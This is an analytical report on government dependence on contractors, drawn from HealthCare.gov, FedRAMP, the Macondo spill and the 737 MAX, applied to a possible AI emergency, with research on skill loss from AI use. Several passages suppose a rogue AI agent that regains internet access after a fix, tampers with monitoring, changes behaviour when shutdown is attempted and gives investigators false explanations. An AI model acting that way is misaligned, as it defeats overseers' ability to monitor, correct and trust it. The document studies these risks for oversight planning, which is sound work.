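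CMS made some technical decisions itself. In January 2012 it told CGI Federal to use an unusual type of database from MarkLogic. CGI Federal warned that its staff lacked experience with the product and recommended a contingency plan. Few people at CMS had developed software with it either. CGI Federal never hired enough specialists, and the database caused trouble for the rest of the project. QSSI used the same product with enough specialists and did not report the same problems. The choice might therefore have worked, but CMS made it without ensuring that CGI Federal, which was responsible for the largest part of the system, could carry it out.

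Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project. Eleven technical reports from an outside reviewer went only to technical staff, while the consulting firm McKinsey gave its recommendations only to senior officials. Bad news became so common that it stopped alarming people. In July 2013 a fairly simple tool for creating accounts failed, and CMS found 105 defects in it. A month before the launch, CMS's leaders asked to see the insurance application working, and CGI Federal showed them still pictures. Two live demonstrations later succeeded, but CMS never managed to test the system from end to end.

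HHS OIG concluded that the lack of clear leadership was the most critical failing, and that a clear leader alone might have corrected many of the others. CMS also had experts it hadn't used. Its chief technology officer, its chief information officer and most of its IT office had played no part in developing the site. It was August before CMS added 60 people from other projects to the 51 technical staff already working on it.

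### Two months of repairs

The website began to fail within two hours of opening, and only six people managed to choose an insurance plan on the first day. The government at first blamed the traffic, which reached 250,000 simultaneous users, five times as many as officials had expected. The login system was the most obvious bottleneck, and it hid worse faults because the programmers had to get through the same login to reach them. Each contractor could monitor only its own part of the system. One of the engineers who came to help said the team often learned from CNN whether the site was working.

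Three weeks after the launch, the department appointed an experienced federal manager to lead the repairs, and the US chief technology officer recruited a small group of engineers and managers from technology companies. They worked alongside the CMS staff and contractors who had built the site, with assignments based on skill regardless of employer. CMS moved the work to one operations centre, bought tools to monitor the whole system, and decided to fix the existing code because starting over would take too long. It also hired QSSI as integrator.

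In early November the site was working 42% of the time. By the end of the month it was working more than 90% of the time and could handle over 35,000 simultaneous users. People could meanwhile apply by phone or on paper, although the call centres had long waits too. By the end of March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

The Coast Guard had tried to regain control by taking the integrator's role away from a contractor, while CMS recovered by giving that role to one. CMS had lacked anyone equipped to do the job, and a contractor could do it as long as capable people directed the work. Boyd reported in Federal Times that the inspector general later recommended that CMS consider whether each complex IT project needed a lead integrator.

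CMS still did not have control over the site's costs after getting it to work. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) criticised the agency's planning and oversight. CMS had agreed to reimburse CGI Federal's costs, including the cost of fixing defects, and the contract's estimated value rose from $58 million to $207 million. According to GAO, CMS refused to pay about $267,000 in fees, or 2% of the total. It replaced CGI Federal with Accenture, whose staff spent their first weeks shadowing CGI Federal's staff to learn the system. Accenture's contract grew from $91 million in January 2014 to over $175 million by June, partly because CMS had added requirements, and important features were still missing.

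### Britain breaks up its big contracts

British MPs described this kind of dependence two years before HealthCare.gov opened. The Public Administration Committee's *Government and IT* (2011) called the government's approach "a recipe for rip-offs" and blamed reliance on a few large contractors combined with a lack of skills inside government. According to the trade magazine Comms Business, the committee found that outsourcing had moved civil servants and their knowledge to suppliers, and that the government no longer understood its own systems well enough. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Government and IT* (2011) mentions claims that the government was paying seven to ten times the normal commercial rate. The government did not collect the figures needed to check this.

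Not everyone liked the criticism. Collins (2011), in *Excerpts from report on GovIT*, quotes an industry analyst who found the summary sensational, though she had not yet read the full report carefully.

In 2011 the government adopted a strategy of avoiding IT contracts worth more than £100 million and splitting up large ones as they expired. It also created the Government Digital Service, a central team of technologists that built the GOV.UK website and later served as the model for the US Digital Service. A new online marketplace made it easier for small companies to sell to departments. In the 2023/24 financial year, small and medium-sized firms won 44% of the spending through the marketplace's cloud section, worth £1.32 billion.

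But departments that no longer had one main contractor had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves. In *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025), Chad Bond of the software company Zaizi says the government "solved the supplier problem" but never developed the technical and commercial skills to manage the new arrangement. The civil service remains especially short of engineers, system designers and commercial specialists. Bond's company benefited from the reforms and sells to the government, so he has a stake in the debate. Still, CMS had similar trouble when it became its own integrator without enough suitable people.

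Bond also gives an example of the approach working. The National Crime Agency replaced large consulting firms with smaller specialists, and work that had taken 8 to 16 months then took two or three weeks. He attributes this partly to the agency's ability to manage its suppliers.

Breaking up contracts did not make it easy for the government to punish a failed supplier. Faults in Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, contributed to the wrongful prosecution of people who ran local branches. According to the Future Governance Forum's *The cycle of dependency*, government lawyers advised that it would be illegal to blacklist a company for its past performance. One critic quoted in the paper thought the state was too dependent on its contractors to restrain them. If the lawyers were right, even a department with an alternative supplier might have been unable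 to exclude Fujitsu.

### Free upgrades and a cloud service nobody could refuse

Meanwhile, governments were moving their software to the cloud, renting computing power and programs that run in companies' data centres. Bond thinks Britain replaced its dependence on integrators with dependence on cloud companies, which now receive more than £1 billion a year from the public sector.

In the United States, a response to security failures increased this dependence. Russian hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies. In 2021 President Biden asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft also gave agencies up to a year's free use of its more advanced security tools and sent consultants to install them. The package that included these tools normally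 cost nearly 60% more than the one many agencies already had.

Former salespeople told ProPublica that Microsoft expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because removing the tools would be expensive and disruptive. The sales teams also encouraged agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products. Another ProPublica article reported that all the military services accepted the offer and later began paying. Jessica Tillipman, who also criticised the 2025 procurement cuts, called the arrangement a classic example of lock-in. Microsoft replied that the White House had asked for urgent help and that agencies remained free to choose other suppliers. The tools improved the government's defences, so refusing them would also have carried a risk. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the offer with the discounts that AI companies gave federal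 agencies in 2025.

A small office called FedRAMP was supposed to check whether cloud services were secure enough for government use. In March 2026 ProPublica described how FedRAMP handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government information. The Justice Department had reviewed and adopted GCC High by early 2020, and other agencies could use it while FedRAMP did its own review. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. Amazon and Google routinely provided such details, but FedRAMP still had not received them from Microsoft after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

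Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team looked at only two of the many services in GCC High and found fundamental problems. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it, but attached a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions of the approval.

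FedRAMP also relied on outside assessors whom Microsoft chose and paid. A former reviewer said two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence because it knew they might not want to criticise a client openly.

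FedRAMP's reviewers recognised that the evidence was inadequate, so in this case the government still had people who could judge the product. But so many agencies depended on GCC High that FedRAMP felt unable to reject it. More engineers might have found the problems sooner, but that would have made little difference unless agencies had waited for the review to finish or had another service to use. In 2025 DOGE cut FedRAMP's staff and budget. ProPublica found that the office had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while it was approving products at a record pace.

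### Losing the teams that had rebuilt expertise

The US Digital Service grew out of the HealthCare.gov failure. It had a counterpart, 18F, at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. 18F built software for agencies and taught them how to hire and supervise contractors. It also published a better template for the quality plans that Burton criticises.

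In early 2025 the GSA dismissed everyone at 18F. Within about a month, more than 20 data scientists, engineers and technical managers had also resigned from the Digital Service, and the government had fired another 40. Meanwhile, the GSA was pressing agencies to cut their contracts with ten large consulting firms, which were due to receive more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. It added nine more firms to the review in May.

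Burton supported the aim but warned that many agencies could no longer function without these companies. The same contract might cover both preparing slides and running a system critical to national security. As with the Pentagon's orders to cut consultants, the government was losing staff who might have taken over the work.

The HealthCare.gov repairs show that a small group of experts can restore an agency's judgement within weeks. But it helped that the failure was obvious, that the president's main domestic policy depended on fixing it, and that the contractors who had written the code were still there. The government dismantled 18F about as quickly as the rescue team had repaired the website, and most of the agencies 18F had advised still had systems to maintain.

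Burton's plan for ending an agency's dependence on a supplier would take several years. The supplier would first document its system and remove its private tools. An independent team would then run the system without help for a few weeks, while the old contract was still in force, to prove that the agency no longer needed the supplier. Burton would prefer a team of government employees, but expects many agencies would have to hire another contractor.

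## Whether the record of outsourcing applies to an AI emergency

Deepwater, Columbia and HealthCare.gov are famous because they went wrong. Inspectors and commissions seldom write long reports about contracts that delivered a sound product on time, so the best-documented cases of outsourcing are mostly failures. If thousands of agencies relied on contractors just as heavily without trouble, lost competence might have had little to do with those failures. Even a reliable finding about ordinary contracts might not apply in an emergency, when officials may have only days to judge a company whose own product has failed. An AI system also differs from a contractor in ways that could make dependence on it more or less dangerous.

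### Comparing ordinary contracts

Governments choose what to outsource, so simple comparisons are misleading. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) models the choice for American cities as a trade-off between an efficient provider and the cost of managing the contract, and finds that the characteristics of both the service and the city help to explain the decision. A city that reasons this way keeps the services that are hardest to supervise in-house, so the work it contracts out will tend to go well. The Coast Guard instead contracted out work that was hard to supervise when it hired an integrator for the most complicated purchase in its history. Comparing its results with such a city's would show little about outsourcing itself, because the work they contracted out was so different.

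*Contract Management Capacity Breakdown* (Joaquin and Greitens, 2012) looked for the loss that the erosion argument predicts by tracking the ability of 537 American local governments to manage contracts from 1997 to 2007. It found changes in some aspects of that ability and discussed whether they amounted to a decline. Its sample gives a fairer picture than a collection of scandals because it did not start from famous failures. But tracking capacity over time cannot show why it changed. A county with a budget crisis might dismiss its contract managers and outsource more work in the same year, and the figures would look the same as if outsourcing had caused the loss.

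Researchers have better evidence that competence affects how contracts turn out. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) combined records of US federal contracts for services and construction with measures of competence at the offices that managed them. Competent offices might receive easier contracts, so the researchers used the deaths of certain employees, which can make an office less competent at a time unrelated to how its contracts are going. If those contracts then run late, the loss of competence probably caused the delay.

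Decarolis and colleagues found that greater competence reduces delays, cost overruns and renegotiations by amounts they call "economically important". Cooperation within the office appeared to be a key reason, which fits Rousse's point about people's ability to organise things together. The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the office less competent. Grief or an unfilled post could also slow the work for a while, but this is still the strongest causal evidence among these studies.

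Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, studied a much more ordinary purchase, road resurfacing. They asked transport officials and road builders in all 50 states about a typical job, five miles of flat two-lane road, and compared the answers with what states paid for such work. Respondents broadly agreed that state transport departments had become more understaffed and that relying on consultants raised costs. They blamed vague project plans partly on consultants and partly on state engineers who lacked time or experience. Vague plans make a job riskier for the builder, who bids higher to allow for surprises.

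The table gives the main statistical associations. A standard deviation measures how much the states typically differ from one another, and a lane-mile is one mile of one lane.

| Difference | Associated difference in cost |
|---|---|
| Concern about the cost of consultants one standard deviation higher | Almost 20% higher, or $70,000 per lane-mile |
| State employees rated "neither low nor high quality" instead of "moderately high quality" | Almost 30% higher |
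| Transport department staff per resident one standard deviation higher | 16% lower |
| One more change to the contract expected during the work | $25,000 more per lane-mile |
| Efforts to attract bidders one standard deviation higher | 17.6% lower, or $65,000 per lane-mile |
| One more bidder on a project | 8.3% lower, or about $30,000 per lane-mile |

These are correlations, as Liscow and colleagues acknowledge. A discussant pointed out in slides published by Brookings (2024) that the study compares participants' opinions with a small sample of costs. People may blame consultants because they already know that their state's roads are expensive. Most purchasing practices in the survey had no clear relationship with cost, and when researchers test many practices, a few can appear to matter by chance.

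The researchers therefore looked more closely at California, where they could see which state engineer had handled each project. Their preliminary estimate is that replacing a construction engineer at the 95th percentile of cost with a median one would save about $220,000 per project, or more than $13 million a year across the state. Comparing engineers within one department removes many of the differences between states, so it comes closer to showing cause. But California did not assign engineers at random, and some may have been given harder projects.

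Liscow and colleagues also describe research on federal purchasing by Warren (2014), who found that contracts became costlier and more likely to need renegotiation when retirements left the remaining officers with more work. Best and colleagues (2023) estimated that differences among purchasing officials and their organisations accounted for nearly 40% of the variation in the prices that Russian public bodies paid for goods.

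This research makes it hard to dismiss Deepwater as bad luck. Competence matters in ordinary contracts too, but when it is weak the usual result is a more expensive road or a late delivery. None of these studies measured whether an office could cope with a dangerous failure. They also provide only limited evidence that governments were losing competence. Liscow and colleagues confirmed from employment records that state transport departments had been shrinking, but a smaller staff is not always a less skilled one. The only evidence on emergencies comes from individual cases, which are famous because they were severe. These cases can't show how often a dependent government fails, but they do show how long it takes to become less dependent during an emergency.

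### The Macondo oil well

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which was unrelated to the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the broken pipe a mile below the surface. *Stopping the Spill*, a preliminary staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how the government tried to supervise a company that knew far more about the problem than the government did.

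The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the only federal agency responsible for understanding deepwater wells. It had at most five employees in Houston, where BP was managing the response. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of his engineering meetings. MMS checked that BP's proposals were safe and followed the regulations, but did not judge whether they were likely to work or suggest alternatives. One employee thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked MMS employees what they would do if the government took over the response, two said they would hire a major oil company.

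BP's knowledge also had gaps. For nearly ten days, engineers tried to close the valves on top of the well using a control panel that operated the wrong part. Transocean, which ran the rig, had rearranged the equipment without properly recording the change. In early May BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak. It told the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High", although a BP executive later said the company's engineers had put it at 50% at best. Other experts in the industry expected the dome to clog with an icy mixture of gas and seawater, and it clogged before it was in place. Government officials had approved the operation without seriously examining BP's plan for dealing with the ice.

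On 10 May President Obama told Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to assemble a team of scientists, which met BP in Houston two days later. Engineers from three national laboratories had already begun helping BP examine the well. Few of them knew much about deepwater drilling, and they had no formal place in the chain of command. They worked on the 18th floor of BP's headquarters, while MMS was on the third. One MMS employee who spent more than two months there never dealt with the scientists. BP answered questions but did not volunteer data, so the scientists had to learn enough about wells to know what to ask for.

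BP began its next major attempt, a top kill, on 26 May, pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's head of engineering later said the method was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing out. The official estimate at the time was 5,000, but the government now puts the flow in early May at about 60,000. Three days of pumping failed, and BP's teams met through the night to work out why. Some of the meetings were closed to the government until an MMS director and a Coast Guard admiral walked into one and said they had a right to be there. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, this was a turning point.

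BP's main explanation was that the blowout had broken pressure-relief disks deep in the well, so the mud had escaped sideways into the rock. If so, sealing the well at the top might force oil up through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. The laboratories calculated that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped that way. But they could not rule out broken disks, and BP and the government set aside plans to seal the well. Several government scientists later decided that the mud had probably failed because the flow was too strong. A better measurement of the flow in May might have led to a different diagnosis and an earlier attempt to seal the well.

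Supervision became much stricter in June. Chu's advisers made BP plan for the worst case, and from 19 June the company had to submit every containment decision for review. The government also insisted that BP put two accurate pressure sensors in a new cap for the well. The old equipment's single sensor could be off by 400 pounds per square inch (psi), and the new ones by only 2 psi. On 15 July, 87 days after the blowout, BP closed the cap and the oil stopped.

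The government had to decide that evening whether the cap could stay shut. It had agreed with BP beforehand on how to interpret the pressure in the well. A reading below 6,000 psi would mean serious damage, and BP would have to reopen the cap within six hours. Above 7,500 psi, the risk of a leak would be low. If the reading fell in between, the test could run for 24 hours. The reading was just over 6,600 psi. Chu's advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and wanted the cap opened, but the Coast Guard's Admiral Kevin Cook reminded everyone that the rules gave them until the next day. Overnight, Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey, working in California from a phone photograph of the pressure curve, built a model that explained the reading without a serious leak, and the cap stayed shut.

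Without scientists of its own, the government would have had only BP's word that the well was sound. But its scientists' first reaction was mistaken, and if the government had relied on it entirely, it might have let the oil flow again. The agreement made before the test gave the scientists time to find their mistake. The players in RAND's AI exercises had no agreed trigger of this kind.

According to the commission's staff, it took the government about five weeks, until late May, to supervise BP effectively. It managed this partly because it already employed physicists and engineers at its national laboratories, and because Exxon, Shell and other companies could check BP's reasoning. The outside experts also wasted some effort. At one point scientists from three laboratories were trying to interpret readings from a pressure gauge that was probably blocked with ice, and BP's head of engineering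 complained that they were slowing the work.

A government could use the same approach in an AI emergency by bringing together its own scientists, the failed company's engineers and the company's rivals. But five weeks would be a long time if an AI agent were spreading through computer networks. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within three days of the 5 July repair. A rogue AI, unlike the oil well, could also interfere with the instruments monitoring it or change its behaviour when engineers tried to shut it down.

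### Between the two 737 MAX crashes

The emergency at Macondo was visibly continuing, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide in 2018 whether a past crash meant another was likely. The FAA had its own engineers and the power to ground aircraft, so it began much better equipped to respond than MMS.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's flight-control software included a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In March 2016, Boeing had redesigned MCAS to give it much more control over the aircraft. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training told investigators that they did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA had originally reserved the right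 to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused Boeing's MCAS software to activate more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed. The FAA's certification engineers did not review the software in detail until after the crash, and for some of them that review provided the first complete explanation of how it worked. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the crash.

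The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes what the FAA did next. Democratic staff wrote the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. It harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but it relies heavily on their own documents and on interviews.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned pilots that a faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly and told them to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. The draft had named the MCAS software, but the FAA removed the name because, its administrator later explained, an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system, and that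 an MCAS failure gave them very different cues from those they had learned to associate with a runaway stabiliser.

In early December FAA staff estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. A review board saw the analysis on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. The official in charge of aviation safety later told the committee that he had not known the details of the analysis.

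The arithmetic makes the decision to wait easier to understand. At a rate of one crash every two years, about 0.3 crashes would be expected in the seven months to July, and the risk would be lower while the fleet was still small. But the analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the expected number of crashes would be roughly ten times as high. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure in a simulator, compared with the four seconds given in FAA guidance. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

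On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation that listed several gaps in the original safety analysis but concluded that none of them broke the rules. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in a series of meetings in early January. A draft FAA review from February found that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the software from Boeing's safety assessment, but it found no violation by Boeing. On 14 February FAA officials described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing was meanwhile proposing that pilots need only read about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate that proposal but warned that the training might be inadequate.

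Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. In the 19 weeks between them, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs. At the time of the second crash, it was aiming to finish the software fix by 12 April. In November it had told an American pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks.

Lost competence explains part of this failure. The FAA had approved software that its own key engineers did not understand, so it spent much of those 19 weeks learning things it should have known before the first passenger flight. By December, however, its staff had worked out that the aircraft was dangerous. As with Columbia, those in charge did not act on a warning from inside the agency. The FAA also had no agreed level of risk above which it would act without waiting for the manufacturer's repair. A later inspector general's review, reported by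 HSToday, recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet.

The FAA acted faster when a panel came off a different version of the 737 MAX over Portland in January 2024, grounding those aircraft within hours, by its own account. It also refused to let Boeing expand production, and its administrator said it was time to "re-examine the delegation of authority" to the company. But a hole in the side of an aircraft is easier to recognise than a software fault, and deciding to ground the aircraft did not require much expertise. Everyday supervision was harder to improve, and that October the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were still not effective.

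An AI warning shot might look more like the Lion Air crash than Macondo. The supplier could switch off the faulty agent, call the incident a one-off and promise an update within weeks. Officials would have to decide whether other customers could safely keep using the same model until the update arrived.

### How an AI system differs from a contractor

BP and Boeing employed the people who understood the product that had failed, and officials needed their data to check what the companies told them. A government facing a failure of its supplier's AI would have the same problem. In other respects, the experience with contractors applies less directly, because an AI system replaces an agency's own staff in a different way than a contractor does. Six differences affect how much of the record applies.

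When an agency outsources a skill, somebody else still has it. The engineers who rescued HealthCare.gov came from technology companies, and Chu's team could consult Exxon. NASA can rebuild its workforce partly by hiring its contractors' employees. If AI took over network administration everywhere, agencies, contractors and their rivals might all stop training administrators, and a licensing agency that wanted its old skills back would have nobody to hire. In this respect, relying on AI is worse than relying on a contractor. But the damage would take years to build up, and if an incident happened in the next few years, many people would still remember how to do the work by hand.

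**Whether officials can question the supplier.** People who work for a contractor can conceal what they know, but they also talk to one another, keep notes and sometimes object. Investigators obtained messages in which Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of a possible simulator training requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Michael DeKort of Lockheed Martin went public with his complaints about the Coast Guard's boats.

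An AI agent is in some ways easier to question than a contractor's engineer, because investigators with access to the model can run it again under slightly different conditions. That could make an AI's honest mistakes easier to investigate than a contractor's. But a rogue agent is harder to investigate, because it may give a false explanation and has no colleague with a conscience who might contradict it.

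Switching AI models can be much faster than replacing a contractor. If the government had replaced BP in the middle of the spill, another oil company would have had to learn about the damaged well. When CMS replaced the main contractor for HealthCare.gov, the new contractor's staff spent weeks shadowing the old one's. Hugging Face switched much faster when it turned to an open model for its investigation. AI has this advantage for tasks like that one, which start with a set of records and end with a report. The advantage shrinks as agencies give AI more continuous control. An agent that runs an agency's network is harder to replace because it has accounts, permissions and connections to other systems, and the staff may not know what all of them are for.

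**Whether one fault reaches every user.** A contractor's weak team usually harms the project it is working on, but a mistake in a shared product can spread widely. By March 2019, 387 aircraft had the same MCAS design, and the Medicaid software error affected 29 states and Washington, DC. Such wide exposure may become normal with AI, since thousands of customers can use the same model on the same day. If that model failed, a replacement might have the same weakness. AI is therefore worse than ordinary outsourcing on this point. However, a supplier can correct a shared model for everyone at once, and reports from many customers could reveal a pattern that would look like a local problem to any one of them. For example, a licensing agency might take eleven false accounts for a clerical error, but finding the same accounts at 50 agencies would rule that out.

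Dependence on AI can grow faster than dependence on contractors. The Pentagon took about ten years to cut its acquisition workforce in half, and NASA took nine to lose more than half of the employees who worked on the shuttle. A contractor has to recruit and train people before it can take on much more work. An AI supplier needs only computing power and the customer's permission, so an agency can extend an AI agent from one office to all of them in weeks. This speed makes AI worse than outsourcing, because an agency can become dependent before the audits and staffing reviews that might catch the problem.

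However, an agency that adopts AI quickly may come to rely heavily on it before staff lose their skills, because an administrator does not forget how a network works on the day an AI agent takes over. For a time, the agency could still recover by hand if it kept the right people and their access to the system. NASA changed more slowly, which gave experienced staff time to leave before anyone needed them.

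**Whether AI can teach the skills it replaces.** A contractor has little reason to train its customer to do without it. Burton had to propose paying suppliers to document their systems before an agency could leave. Chu's scientists did get data from BP and advice from its rivals, but only because there was an emergency. An AI system could, at little cost, explain an old piece of code, write a manual for it, set practice exercises and answer basic questions as often as needed. Teaching is where AI has the clearest potential to be better than a contractor, and it could help even agencies that never had the skill.

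Whether that happens depends on how an agency uses the system. A manager who buys an agent to save staff time may be unwilling to use some of that time for lessons. The agency would also have to start the lessons before an incident, while it could still check what the agent taught against the knowledge of people who had done the job themselves. If it waited until after an incident, it would be learning about the network from the system it was trying to investigate.

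## Whether people and organisations lose skills when AI does the work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that gives a reason to expect staff to lose skills when AI takes over their work. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people the cases that the machine cannot handle. Those are the hardest cases, and people used to prepare for them by doing the routine work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates the argument that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator will be to step in when it matters most.

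When AI does a job, people who knew how to do it may forget parts of it, newcomers may never learn it, and people who still have the skill may stop paying attention. These would be different problems for a licensing agency with a rogue AI agent. An administrator who had stopped watching the network could still repair it once somebody alerted them. One who had forgotten the procedures could relearn them, given time, but one who had never run a network would have to start from nothing. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that the loss of an existing skill is the easiest of these harms to notice and, in principle, to reverse, because the remedy is to resume practising.

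### Doctors who searched with AI and then without it

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall.

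The study did not assign patients at random, and other doctors soon challenged the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though they would be expected to if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

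*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
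|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences among patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

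The trial could have missed a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Trainees also improve with time, which might have hidden any harm from the AI. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less while the AI was on. The Polish doctors may have lost the habit of searching the whole screen while still being able to recognise an adenoma.

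A temporary loss of skill could still matter in an emergency. If the licensing agency switched off its agent tonight, its administrators would be working without AI only hours after relying on it. Their situation would be more like that of the Polish doctors than the Norwegian doctors, who had months to readjust.

### Learning a skill with AI at hand

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library new to them, Trio, which is used to run several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

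The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, the gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding what is wrong with code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

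How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns. Programmers who handed over the whole job finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Those who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. However, only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern describes a handful of programmers, and more diligent people may have chosen the patterns with higher scores. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't test what they would remember a month later.

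Larger trials have found a similar effect on much simpler work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, then lost access to it without warning and was given three more. That group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while a group that had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

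That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The remaining loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI.

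A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The participants who copied answers had probably missed a warm-up that the others got, and some may have lost patience when the help disappeared. They also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that AI harms independent ability in every task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly cautions that this group of experiments does not by itself show lasting skill loss.

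Other trials have found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, some with AI and some without. Students who had used AI did better on a test without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. The gain lasted for those who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse after losing it, and less educated participants did slightly better.

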